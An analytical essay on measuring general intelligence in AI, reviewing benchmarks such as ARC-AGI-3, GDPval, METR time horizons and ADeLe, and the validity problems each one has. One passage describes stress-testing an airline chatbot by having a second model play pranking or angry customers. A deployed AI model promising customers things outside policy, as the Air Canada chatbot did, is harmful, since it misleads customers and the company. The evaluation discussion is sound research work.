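No machine could meet this standard, because some mechanism always explains what a machine does. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, it would not follow that people had never been intelligent. "Predicting text" also describes what developers train a model to do, not how it reaches a particular answer. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers arguments like Vannacci's and arguments that models'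 apparently humanlike behaviour breaks down in new situations. It finds that neither kind rules out machine minds.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a better argument about mechanisms in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe a study in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. Such a difference matters in practice because it indicates where a model is likely to go wrong, even if its score matches people's.

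Some of their other points are weaker. They say that AI's solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombine existing techniques, but many human proofs do the same, and people don't usually take that as a sign that mathematicians lack general intelligence. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of abandoning the original idea of AGI, citing Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of that idea. But Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on results, so they agree with Chen and colleagues on whether behaviour is enough.

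### Inferring a cause from a correct answer

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, by Herbert Roitblat, argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like working out who took the cookies from an empty jar. A system with general intelligence would pass, but a system without it might pass too. For example, people could sort the possible ARC puzzles by type and label each type with its rule, so that a model only had to look up the label. The people would then have done the reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models have been trained on invented puzzles, which would be a more realistic version of the same problem.

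Roitblat is right that the conclusion does not follow with certainty. But doctors infer diseases from symptoms by comparing how likely the symptoms would be under each possible cause, and evaluators can do the same with test results:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with general intelligence ÷ chance of passing without it).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general intelligence, and that a system with general intelligence would pass a given benchmark 90% of the time. If a system without it could pass 60% of the time by practising similar tasks, a pass raises their estimate only to about 27%. If practice would work just 3% of the time, a pass raises it to about 88%. Designers who write unusual games and keep them secret are trying to make passing through practice that unlikely.

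They have only partly succeeded. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Its entry can run offline, without connecting to a large commercial model. The score is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup, although the competition used a different set of hidden games. It would be odd to conclude that a system built for the contest is closer to AGI than Astra, so a score of around 70% must be possible without much general ability.

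Under the formula, anyone who gives general intelligence no chance of existing starts with odds of zero, and multiplying zero by any test result still gives zero. Chen and colleagues' disputed assumption is therefore necessary for the scores to count as evidence. It doesn't require certainty, though, and someone who doubts that general intelligence exists could change their mind as results came in. But they would need to know what general intelligence is to estimate how likely a system that has it would be to pass. If the term just means "whatever produces high scores", such a system passes by definition, and the pass explains nothing.

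### How often designers check what they measure

The calculation also needs good information about what a test measures, and this is often missing. In their review of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recorded how often the designers took various precautions:

| Precaution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
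| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely accepted one. The lack of statistics is particularly worrying for claims about progress, because without them nobody can tell whether a small lead over another model, or over people, is just due to luck.

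These figures come from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024 on many kinds of abilities, so they don't describe recent AGI tests in particular. They also depend on reviewers' judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same article was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues recommend checking for skills that a test requires but is not meant to measure, such as following a strict answer format. As Astra's two scores illustrate, a test of how efficiently a system learns can turn into a test of how well it takes notes. ARC Prize could distinguish the two only by running the games both ways.

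### What would justify the claim

If AGI means matching people across a stated range of tasks, showing that it exists requires testing one system across that range, under stated conditions and against a pass mark set in advance. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed roughly this kind of test, with ten very different tasks, and would count completing at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require superintelligence rather than AGI, but the two sides at least have a definite list to argue about. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

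A claim that one general capacity explains the results needs further evidence. Its proponents should be able to predict how a system will do on tasks quite unlike those it has already done. Critics who think the system has many separate skills could make their own predictions, and the test results would favour one side or the other. Developers would also have to let independent researchers examine the training data, since otherwise nobody could estimate how much of a high score came from training on similar tasks.

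Evidence about how a system reaches its answers would help too. In the standard setup, ARC Prize could read the notes Astra kept while playing. They recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that Astra had invented for each game, which makes it unlikely that Astra was just recalling solutions. Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs such models of the world, was impressed, but he said in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question was how robust the ability is. With the adapter, ARC Prize could not see part of the reasoning that Astra carried from one turn to the next, so there is less evidence about how Astra achieved the higher of its two scores.

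Gopnik's view rests partly on a conflict between fast, flexible learning and long-term planning, and that part can also be tested. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the adults who finished them, and planned its moves well enough to win. That is some evidence that machines can combine the two, though the games are shorter than most long-term plans. A serious case against her view would require similar results on projects lasting weeks or months. Even then, the learning and the planning might be separate abilities that happen not to conflict in machines.

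## Measuring breadth and speed of learning

Someone who doubts that general intelligence exists may still want to know how widely a system succeeds or how quickly it learns. Several groups of researchers think evaluators can measure these things without assuming that a single capacity explains them. They propose tracking how success falls as tasks get harder, rating each task for the abilities it requires, or timing how fast a system learns new skills.

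### Success at each level of difficulty

Suppose the timetable team writes questions spread evenly along a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. System E answers every question up to difficulty 5 and none of the harder ones. System F answers half of the questions at every difficulty. Both score 50%, but a traveller with an easy question can rely only on E.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, plot curves that show this difference, with difficulty along the bottom and the share of tasks solved up the side. E's curve stays at 100% and then drops straight to zero, while F's is a flat line at 50%. They calculate two numbers from each curve. Capability is the area under it, and generality measures how close it comes to a clean drop like E's:

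- **Capability:** Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, where ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at difficulty h.
- **Spread:** S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh. M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks.
- **Generality:** Γ = 1/S.

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| F | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
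| G | None up to difficulty 5, all beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

High generality makes a system predictable. If two systems each succeed at every task up to some level of difficulty and fail at all harder ones, the more capable system can do everything the other can, and anyone who knows a task's difficulty can tell whether either system will manage it.

The calculation uses only one system's results, so it doesn't require a general factor in a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no factor that explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Some of those people were still very general, in the sense that they solved the easier mazes and failed only the harder ones. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but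 were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed simpler ones that followed a different kind of pattern.

### A faulty version of the formula

Dhar and colleagues use this measure to argue that generality is all an evaluation needs. They credit it to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues but print a different formula for the spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

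where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Generality is still 1/S. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, h̄ is H/2, and the squared spread is

S² = ∫₀ᴴ (h − H/2)² dh = H³/12.

The spread therefore grows as the system gets better. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11. A system that solves a random 1% of the tasks at every difficulty has a generality of about 1.10, ten times that of the system that solves them all. One that solves only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 has the highest generality of the four, 3.46. The formula gives higher scores when successes are fewer and fall within a narrower range of difficulty, which is nearly the opposite of what Dhar and colleagues want.

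The 2021 formula avoids this. For a clean drop at H, M is H²/2 and Ψ is H, so 2M − Ψ² is zero whatever H is. Dhar and colleagues could easily correct their version, but the correction would not support their claim that generality is enough. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposed an early form of the measure, compares a system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, although the first is clearly more capable. A system that solves nothing also has zero spread under the 2021 formula. An evaluator therefore needs to measure capability as well as generality.

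### Where the difficulty scale comes from

Both numbers depend on how the evaluator measures difficulty. Sometimes the scale comes from the task, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember. In other cases, evaluators call a task hard because many people or systems fail it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species to show how much the choice of difficulty measure can matter. They first counted a flower as difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By that measure, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree, a program that sorts things through a series of questions. They then measured difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. Two other programs now ranked as the most capable and the most general, although every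 program's answers were the same as before.

Choosing a measure of difficulty is harder when the tasks are varied, because people and machines struggle with different things. A calculator multiplies twelve-digit numbers instantly but can't recognise a friend's voice. Its successes look scattered on a scale based on what people find hard, and people's successes look scattered on a scale based on the amount of computation. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues that any measure of difficulty is ambiguous if it ignores who is doing the task. A specialist may do well on problems in one range of difficulty and worse on both harder and easier ones.

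The curve also requires the evaluator to choose the tasks, since each point is an average over tasks of the same difficulty. If half the tasks at every difficulty were arithmetic and half were conversation, a perfect calculator would have the same flat line as system F. If all the tasks were arithmetic, the calculator would have infinite generality. The measure shows how consistently a system handles easier tasks before harder ones, but a high value indicates breadth only if the evaluator has chosen a broad set of tasks.

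### Rating what each task demands

A single difficulty scale also does not show why a task is hard. A question about drug doses may require chemistry, arithmetic or just careful reading of a long record. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

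In their method, ADeLe, a language model (GPT-4o) first rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale, following written descriptions and examples. Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Next, they test a model on the questions and plot its success rate against difficulty on each scale. At each level they use only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale, so that a failure is more likely to reflect the ability being measured. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, they use the ratings to forecast which new questions the model will answer correctly.

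The ratings help explain results that seem to conflict. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems, so a reader could use its scores to argue either that AI can reason or that it can't. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4 and 5. A typical GSM8K question had demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the olympiad problems had demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The ratings also show when a benchmark is mislabelled. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions in a benchmark of medical calculations differed mainly in how much careful searching through information they required.

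To test the forecasts, they trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and that language model's past results. They report how often a forecast gives a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect forecasts would score 1.

| Questions to forecast | Average result |
|---|---|
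| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to make the same forecasts directly from the text of the questions. It did as well as the ratings-based forecasts on familiar tasks, but its results fell further on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks. The ratings-based forecasts are still far from certain, especially for unfamiliar benchmarks, which most resemble using a system for a new purpose.

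Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, reports that forecasts for models including GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. That seems to be a misreading. Zhou and colleagues report 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and this figure measures how well the forecasts rank pairs of questions, not the share of forecasts that were right.

### What the list of abilities assumes

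The ADeLe Team states that its method assumes all cognitive tasks have "common grounds". The team thinks a moderate number of basic abilities can describe any task, and that humans, animals and machines may all have these abilities to different degrees. Like the ten-faculty profile of Burnell and colleagues, the method does not require a single general intelligence.

But the method is closer to realism than to the bare generality that Dhar and colleagues recommend. Their formula for realism allows a model's inner property to be a list of numbers, and an ability profile is a list of 18 numbers. If the profiles helped to predict success on new tasks, that would count against their claim that such a property adds nothing useful. So far the evidence is indirect, because the best forecasts used the questions' ratings and the model's record, not its profile. The ratings might predict failure because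 they track what makes questions hard, even if models don't have 18 separate abilities.

It is also unclear whether 18 is the right number of scales. In an earlier preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that six of the scales gave "comparably high predictive power". In the 2026 version, they say that no subset of the list, and no alternative list, came close to the full one in predictive or explanatory power. The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers check how well it predicts. These statements are hard to reconcile. If six scales predict nearly as well as 18, accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the longer list describes real divisions between abilities.

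Other researchers rate tasks differently. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates 19,535 questions on eight scales, including planning and memory for past events. Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales include neither, so a system could have an excellent profile and still forget a couple's wishes halfway through organising their wedding. *RouteAlign* (2026) gives each task a single level of difficulty and ten weights that add up to one, so giving more weight to knowledge leaves less for everything else. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, can rate a task as extremely demanding in both knowledge and reasoning.

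The method also uses human ability to set its levels, although it doesn't compare a model's score with a human average. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for roughly one person in 100 to be able to solve a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They describe this as a rule of thumb that needs proper calibration. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts the calibration by estimating how many people worldwide could answer each question. A question that one in ten graduates but only one in 100 people worldwide could answer would be at level 2 on a scale for graduates and level 3 on a scale for everyone.

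Demand profiles avoid one assumption, because forecasting success on a particular task doesn't require deciding how much that task counts towards everything a human can do. However, Zhou and colleagues have tested the forecasts only on written questions whose answers a computer can mark, and on models no newer than early 2025. Very few of their questions reach level 5, so the scales need harder questions before they can describe current models well.

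### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

A profile describes what a system can do now, which may matter less if it can learn the rest quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues, who think humans are too specialised to serve as the model of general intelligence, propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring how quickly it acquires new skills.

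They argue that speed of adaptation is a clear measure, whereas testing performance requires an endless list of tasks. But they don't describe a test, and designing one would involve several choices. Suppose systems P and Q both learn to plan nurses' shifts, and the evaluator counts 90% as competent:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score before practice | 60% | 10% |
| Attempts needed to reach 90% | 200 | 400 |
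| Points gained per 100 attempts | 15 | 20 |
| Time per attempt | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Time needed to reach 90% | 33 minutes | 7 minutes |

P needs fewer attempts, but Q improves more with each attempt and finishes sooner. P may also have had a head start because its developers trained it on similar schedules. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for such prior experience, but a measure of speed alone does not. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to use a fresh copy of the system for each new task. If the same copy has to learn them all, a system that forgets shift planning while learning bookkeeping will do badly, but a test with fresh copies won't reveal the forgetting.

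A test of SAI would also have to limit how much help engineers could give. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They attribute its success to training and design choices made for that one task. AlphaFold shows the value of a specialist, but it provides little evidence of how fast an AI system can adapt by itself, because researchers made those choices.

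ARC-AGI-3 is an existing test of this general kind. It counts the actions a system needs in unfamiliar games. Extending it to everything people can learn would again require an endless list of tasks, since a system could learn games quickly and bookkeeping slowly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered applying their difficulty curves to learning but left it for later work. How hard a task is to learn depends on how much teaching the learner gets and on what it can already do. For example, an animal can't learn to search for food until it can recognise food.

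Goldfeder and colleagues also reject human baselines as a guide to progress, but an evaluator cannot tell whether a system exceeds humans at a task without knowing how well humans do it. The evaluator would still have to decide whether to test average people or experts, and how long to let them practise.

The definition of SAI, like Chollet's, does not require a single capacity. But a system's speed on tested tasks can predict its speed on others only if the tasks are connected in some way. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such a connection, since they think fast adaptation will depend on "generic knowledge" and on an internal model of the world that a system can use for planning. Someone who believes in general intelligence might say this is much of what they meant by the term. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that they are only suggesting how to build SAI, and that their definition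 would allow a collection of specialists.

### Who decides which tasks are important

The abstract of their paper gives a narrower definition, in which SAI has to exceed humans only at "anything important that we can do". A system that could never learn to juggle might meet this definition, though it would fail the broader one. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined usefulness or decided how to determine importance. They mention economic value and agreement within society as options, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument.

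The two are hard to keep separate. SAI's proponents reject some definitions of AGI because no learner can be good at every possible task. They avoid the same objection by limiting SAI to tasks that humans can do or that are useful. Whether SAI is feasible therefore depends partly on which tasks count as useful and whether those tasks have enough in common for one system to learn them quickly.

The choice could also decide which system ranks higher. Suppose system R learns to trade bonds in one day and to recognise diseases in cassava plants in 30, while system S takes 30 days to learn bond trading and one to learn the cassava task. If bond trading gets 90% of the weight because banks will pay more for it, R's average is 3.9 days and S's is 27.1. If cassava gets 90% because far more people depend on the crop for food, the averages swap. Measuring importance by economic value gives more influence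 to people with more money to spend. Relying on agreement within society would avoid that, but somebody would have to decide whom to ask and what to do when people disagree.

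## Measuring particular tasks and paid work

Evaluators can test a system on particular tasks, describe the conditions and claim nothing about other tasks. They then don't have to decide how much every human task counts. Some critics of AGI want the whole field to work this way, and several recent measures of paid work partly do.

### The case against a single goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

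- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and seem to share a goal, but mean different things by it.
- **Bad science:** vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot prove anyone wrong.
- **Presumed neutrality:** researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** luck, money or fashion decides which goals people adopt.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
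- **Normalized exclusion:** the people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, get little say in its goals.

The charge of bad science is mostly about measurement. If a goal is vague, so are the experiments meant to show progress towards it. One result is weak external validity, meaning a measurement may not match the real-world thing it is supposed to capture. For example, some researchers described a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such claims use an everyday word without considering whether the model's ability matches the human one.

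They also say that AI papers often confuse engineering with science. An engineer can show that a new system scores higher than an old one, but a scientist testing a hypothesis should also say beforehand which results would count against it. Researchers also often present exploratory work, which looks for patterns, as if it had confirmed a prediction. Suppose a team believes its new model is more general than the old one and compares them on 20 benchmarks. If the models are equally good, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team can then cite that result as support, because its hypothesis didn't specify which benchmarks should improve.

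By one count, "general" has at least eight meanings in machine learning. They include the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it does well on examples it did not see in training. For example, a chess program can play well from positions it has never seen and still do nothing but play chess. When an evaluator reports that a system "generalizes," readers therefore need to know which meaning applies.

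Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. One such goal might be to help rural clinics catch eye disease earlier, and the clinics could check progress by counting missed cases.

A specific criterion for AGI may still not test for generality. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check whether the systems had met this target, but a single very profitable product might meet it without doing a wide range of tasks.

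Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people value AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. This is a reasonable argument about what researchers should aim for, but it doesn't settle what they should measure. A health service can have separate goals for cancer, heart disease and depression and still publish life expectancy. If the field wants one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

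### Tests fitted to a use

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) start from the needs of people who build products on language models. They argue that a benchmark can either aim for generality or be valid and useful. One of their examples is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a laboratory puzzle about which meal to eat first, wrasse found the best solution faster than chimpanzees. Someone building an artificial wrasse would need to know whether it dealt well with the fish it cleaned, not whether it could do school mathematics.

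Saxon and colleagues want tests that cover one concrete task whose limits an expert in the field can describe. They also want the tests to generate new cases each time, so that models cannot memorize the answers, and to run easily on a customer's own model with the customer's rules.

Saxon and colleagues illustrate this with Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. To catch such failures, a developer could write down the airline's rules and have a second language model play difficult customers, such as a child playing pranks or an angry stranded traveller. A program could then check each reply against the rules. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot used a GPT-type model, and point out that good scores on general benchmarks did not reveal the problem in advance. The presumption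 is probably wrong, because the customer consulted the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, but the proposed test would work for any chatbot.

They think this work needs specialists, whom they call "model metrologists" after metrology, the science of measurement. Galileo made his own instruments, but modern astronomers rely on large teams of telescope builders. In AI, the people who build models also build most of the benchmarks, and they have reasons to prefer tests that attract citations or make a product look good.

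The proposal makes the sampling problem much smaller, since an airline can list its refund rules, whereas nobody can list everything a human can do. But the simulated customers are still a sample, and the test will miss failures if real customers behave in ways the second model rarely produces.

A narrow test can also be a bad one. SWE-bench Verified tests whether systems can fix real faults in software. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra describes this as the most visible case of wider problems with coding tests, including wrong answer keys and models that have seen the material in training. Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the score gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified were smaller than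 the errors in its tests. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Professional work judged by experts

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do tasks from real jobs. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. OpenAI selected them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, choosing the occupations in each sector that consist mainly of knowledge work and have the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

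For each task, an expert and a model produce the finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts in the same occupation compare the two without knowing which is which. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge its work to be at least as good as the expert's. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

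These percentages are easy to misread because ties count in the model's favour. A model exactly as good as the experts would score 60% if the graders called 20% of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly. The graders also compare the model's work with one expert's answer to each task, so a score of 83% does not mean that the model is better than 83% of lawyers.

Scores based on comparison with an expert also have a ceiling, because they cannot measure further improvement once a model wins or ties nearly every time. Hu found this problem in ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests. The top ten systems had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them only against the median human, although nearly half of the runs beat that human. Hu recommends giving graded credit for the underlying quantity, such as a program's speed.

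GDPval has a better sampling frame than most benchmarks because it starts from a list of occupations and their economic weight. But the model receives all the files and instructions it needs and makes one attempt. An accountant may have to find out what the client wants, discover that a receipt is missing and redo the work after a complaint. GDPval results therefore support claims about well-specified professional tasks, but not about whole jobs.

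### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. The median project took about 11.5 hours, and the average was nearly 29 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

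In autumn 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Developers have released much stronger agents since. The percentage also gives a small logo the same weight as a large architectural model. If the six projects had each been worth the median price of about $200, they would have made up less than 1% of the set's total value of more than $140,000.

In the same autumn, the best model matched or beat experts in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons, while the best agent completed one in 40 of the freelance projects. Both tests covered paid work, but the freelance projects were longer, and many required video or three-dimensional designs, which the systems of the time handled badly. People who read only one of the reports might have concluded that AI was about to replace half of all professionals or almost none, depending on which one they read.

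### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a system's ability in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the non-profit that devised the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the system takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

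METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. This is a difficulty curve like those of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

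A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks of about that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take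 a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The estimates became less precise as systems improved, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the better systems. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress at the November rate. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks.

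Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

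This unevenness matters to anyone who uses the horizon to judge how fast AI is progressing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that if benchmarks can only rank models, they cannot show whether progress is speeding up, because that requires a scale with equal steps. According to Fithian's results, doubling the horizon is a bigger achievement at some lengths than at others, so hours of work do not provide such a scale, although they appear to.

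### From software to everything

METR's published time horizons are based mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR denies that a system with a two-hour horizon can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times also measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not cover a day's work by an employee who knows the project well.

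These qualifications are easily lost. The headline of Faisal's article says that AI can finish "a week's worth of human work" but still fails a test of judgement. It doesn't mention software, so a reader could think the result applies to any task that doesn't require judgement.

The November update included some tasks that do require it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but METR wants to know whether AI can automate research that includes both. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore does not show that a model can do the whole job.

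*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the estimates were converted from scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR's hours, not measured directly, and the companies may define tasks differently. Still, the conversion assumes that a model's general score determines how long a task it can complete, while the companies' data suggest that this length depends heavily on the type of work.

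The conditions a model works under can matter as much as the type of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model cannot write out its reasoning. The working-week figure is for the same model, though the two aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks. A time horizon is informative only alongside the tasks, the success rate and the tools the system could use.

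### Breadth in law

Lawmakers can refer to AI models with many uses without mentioning general intelligence. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and is suitable for integration into a variety of other systems. The definition includes no comparison with humans and no explanation of what causes the model's breadth.

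As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines make exceptions for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, even if its training took ten times as many calculations.

People could disagree about how many tasks make a wide range and how well a model must do them under this definition. But a court could settle such a dispute by looking at what the model does, much as it might decide whether a shop is a general store. It would not have to decide whether one capacity explains success at all those tasks.

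Capability matters more in the Act's stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also consider benchmark results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of flaws in benchmarks and warns that people trust them too much, just as they are becoming more important in regulation. A definition that avoids general intelligence can therefore still depend on tests that don't measure what their designers claim.

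### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has written a book about benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them. In an earlier essay, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings of models, not measurements of how good each model is.

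His best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy scores themselves do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar.

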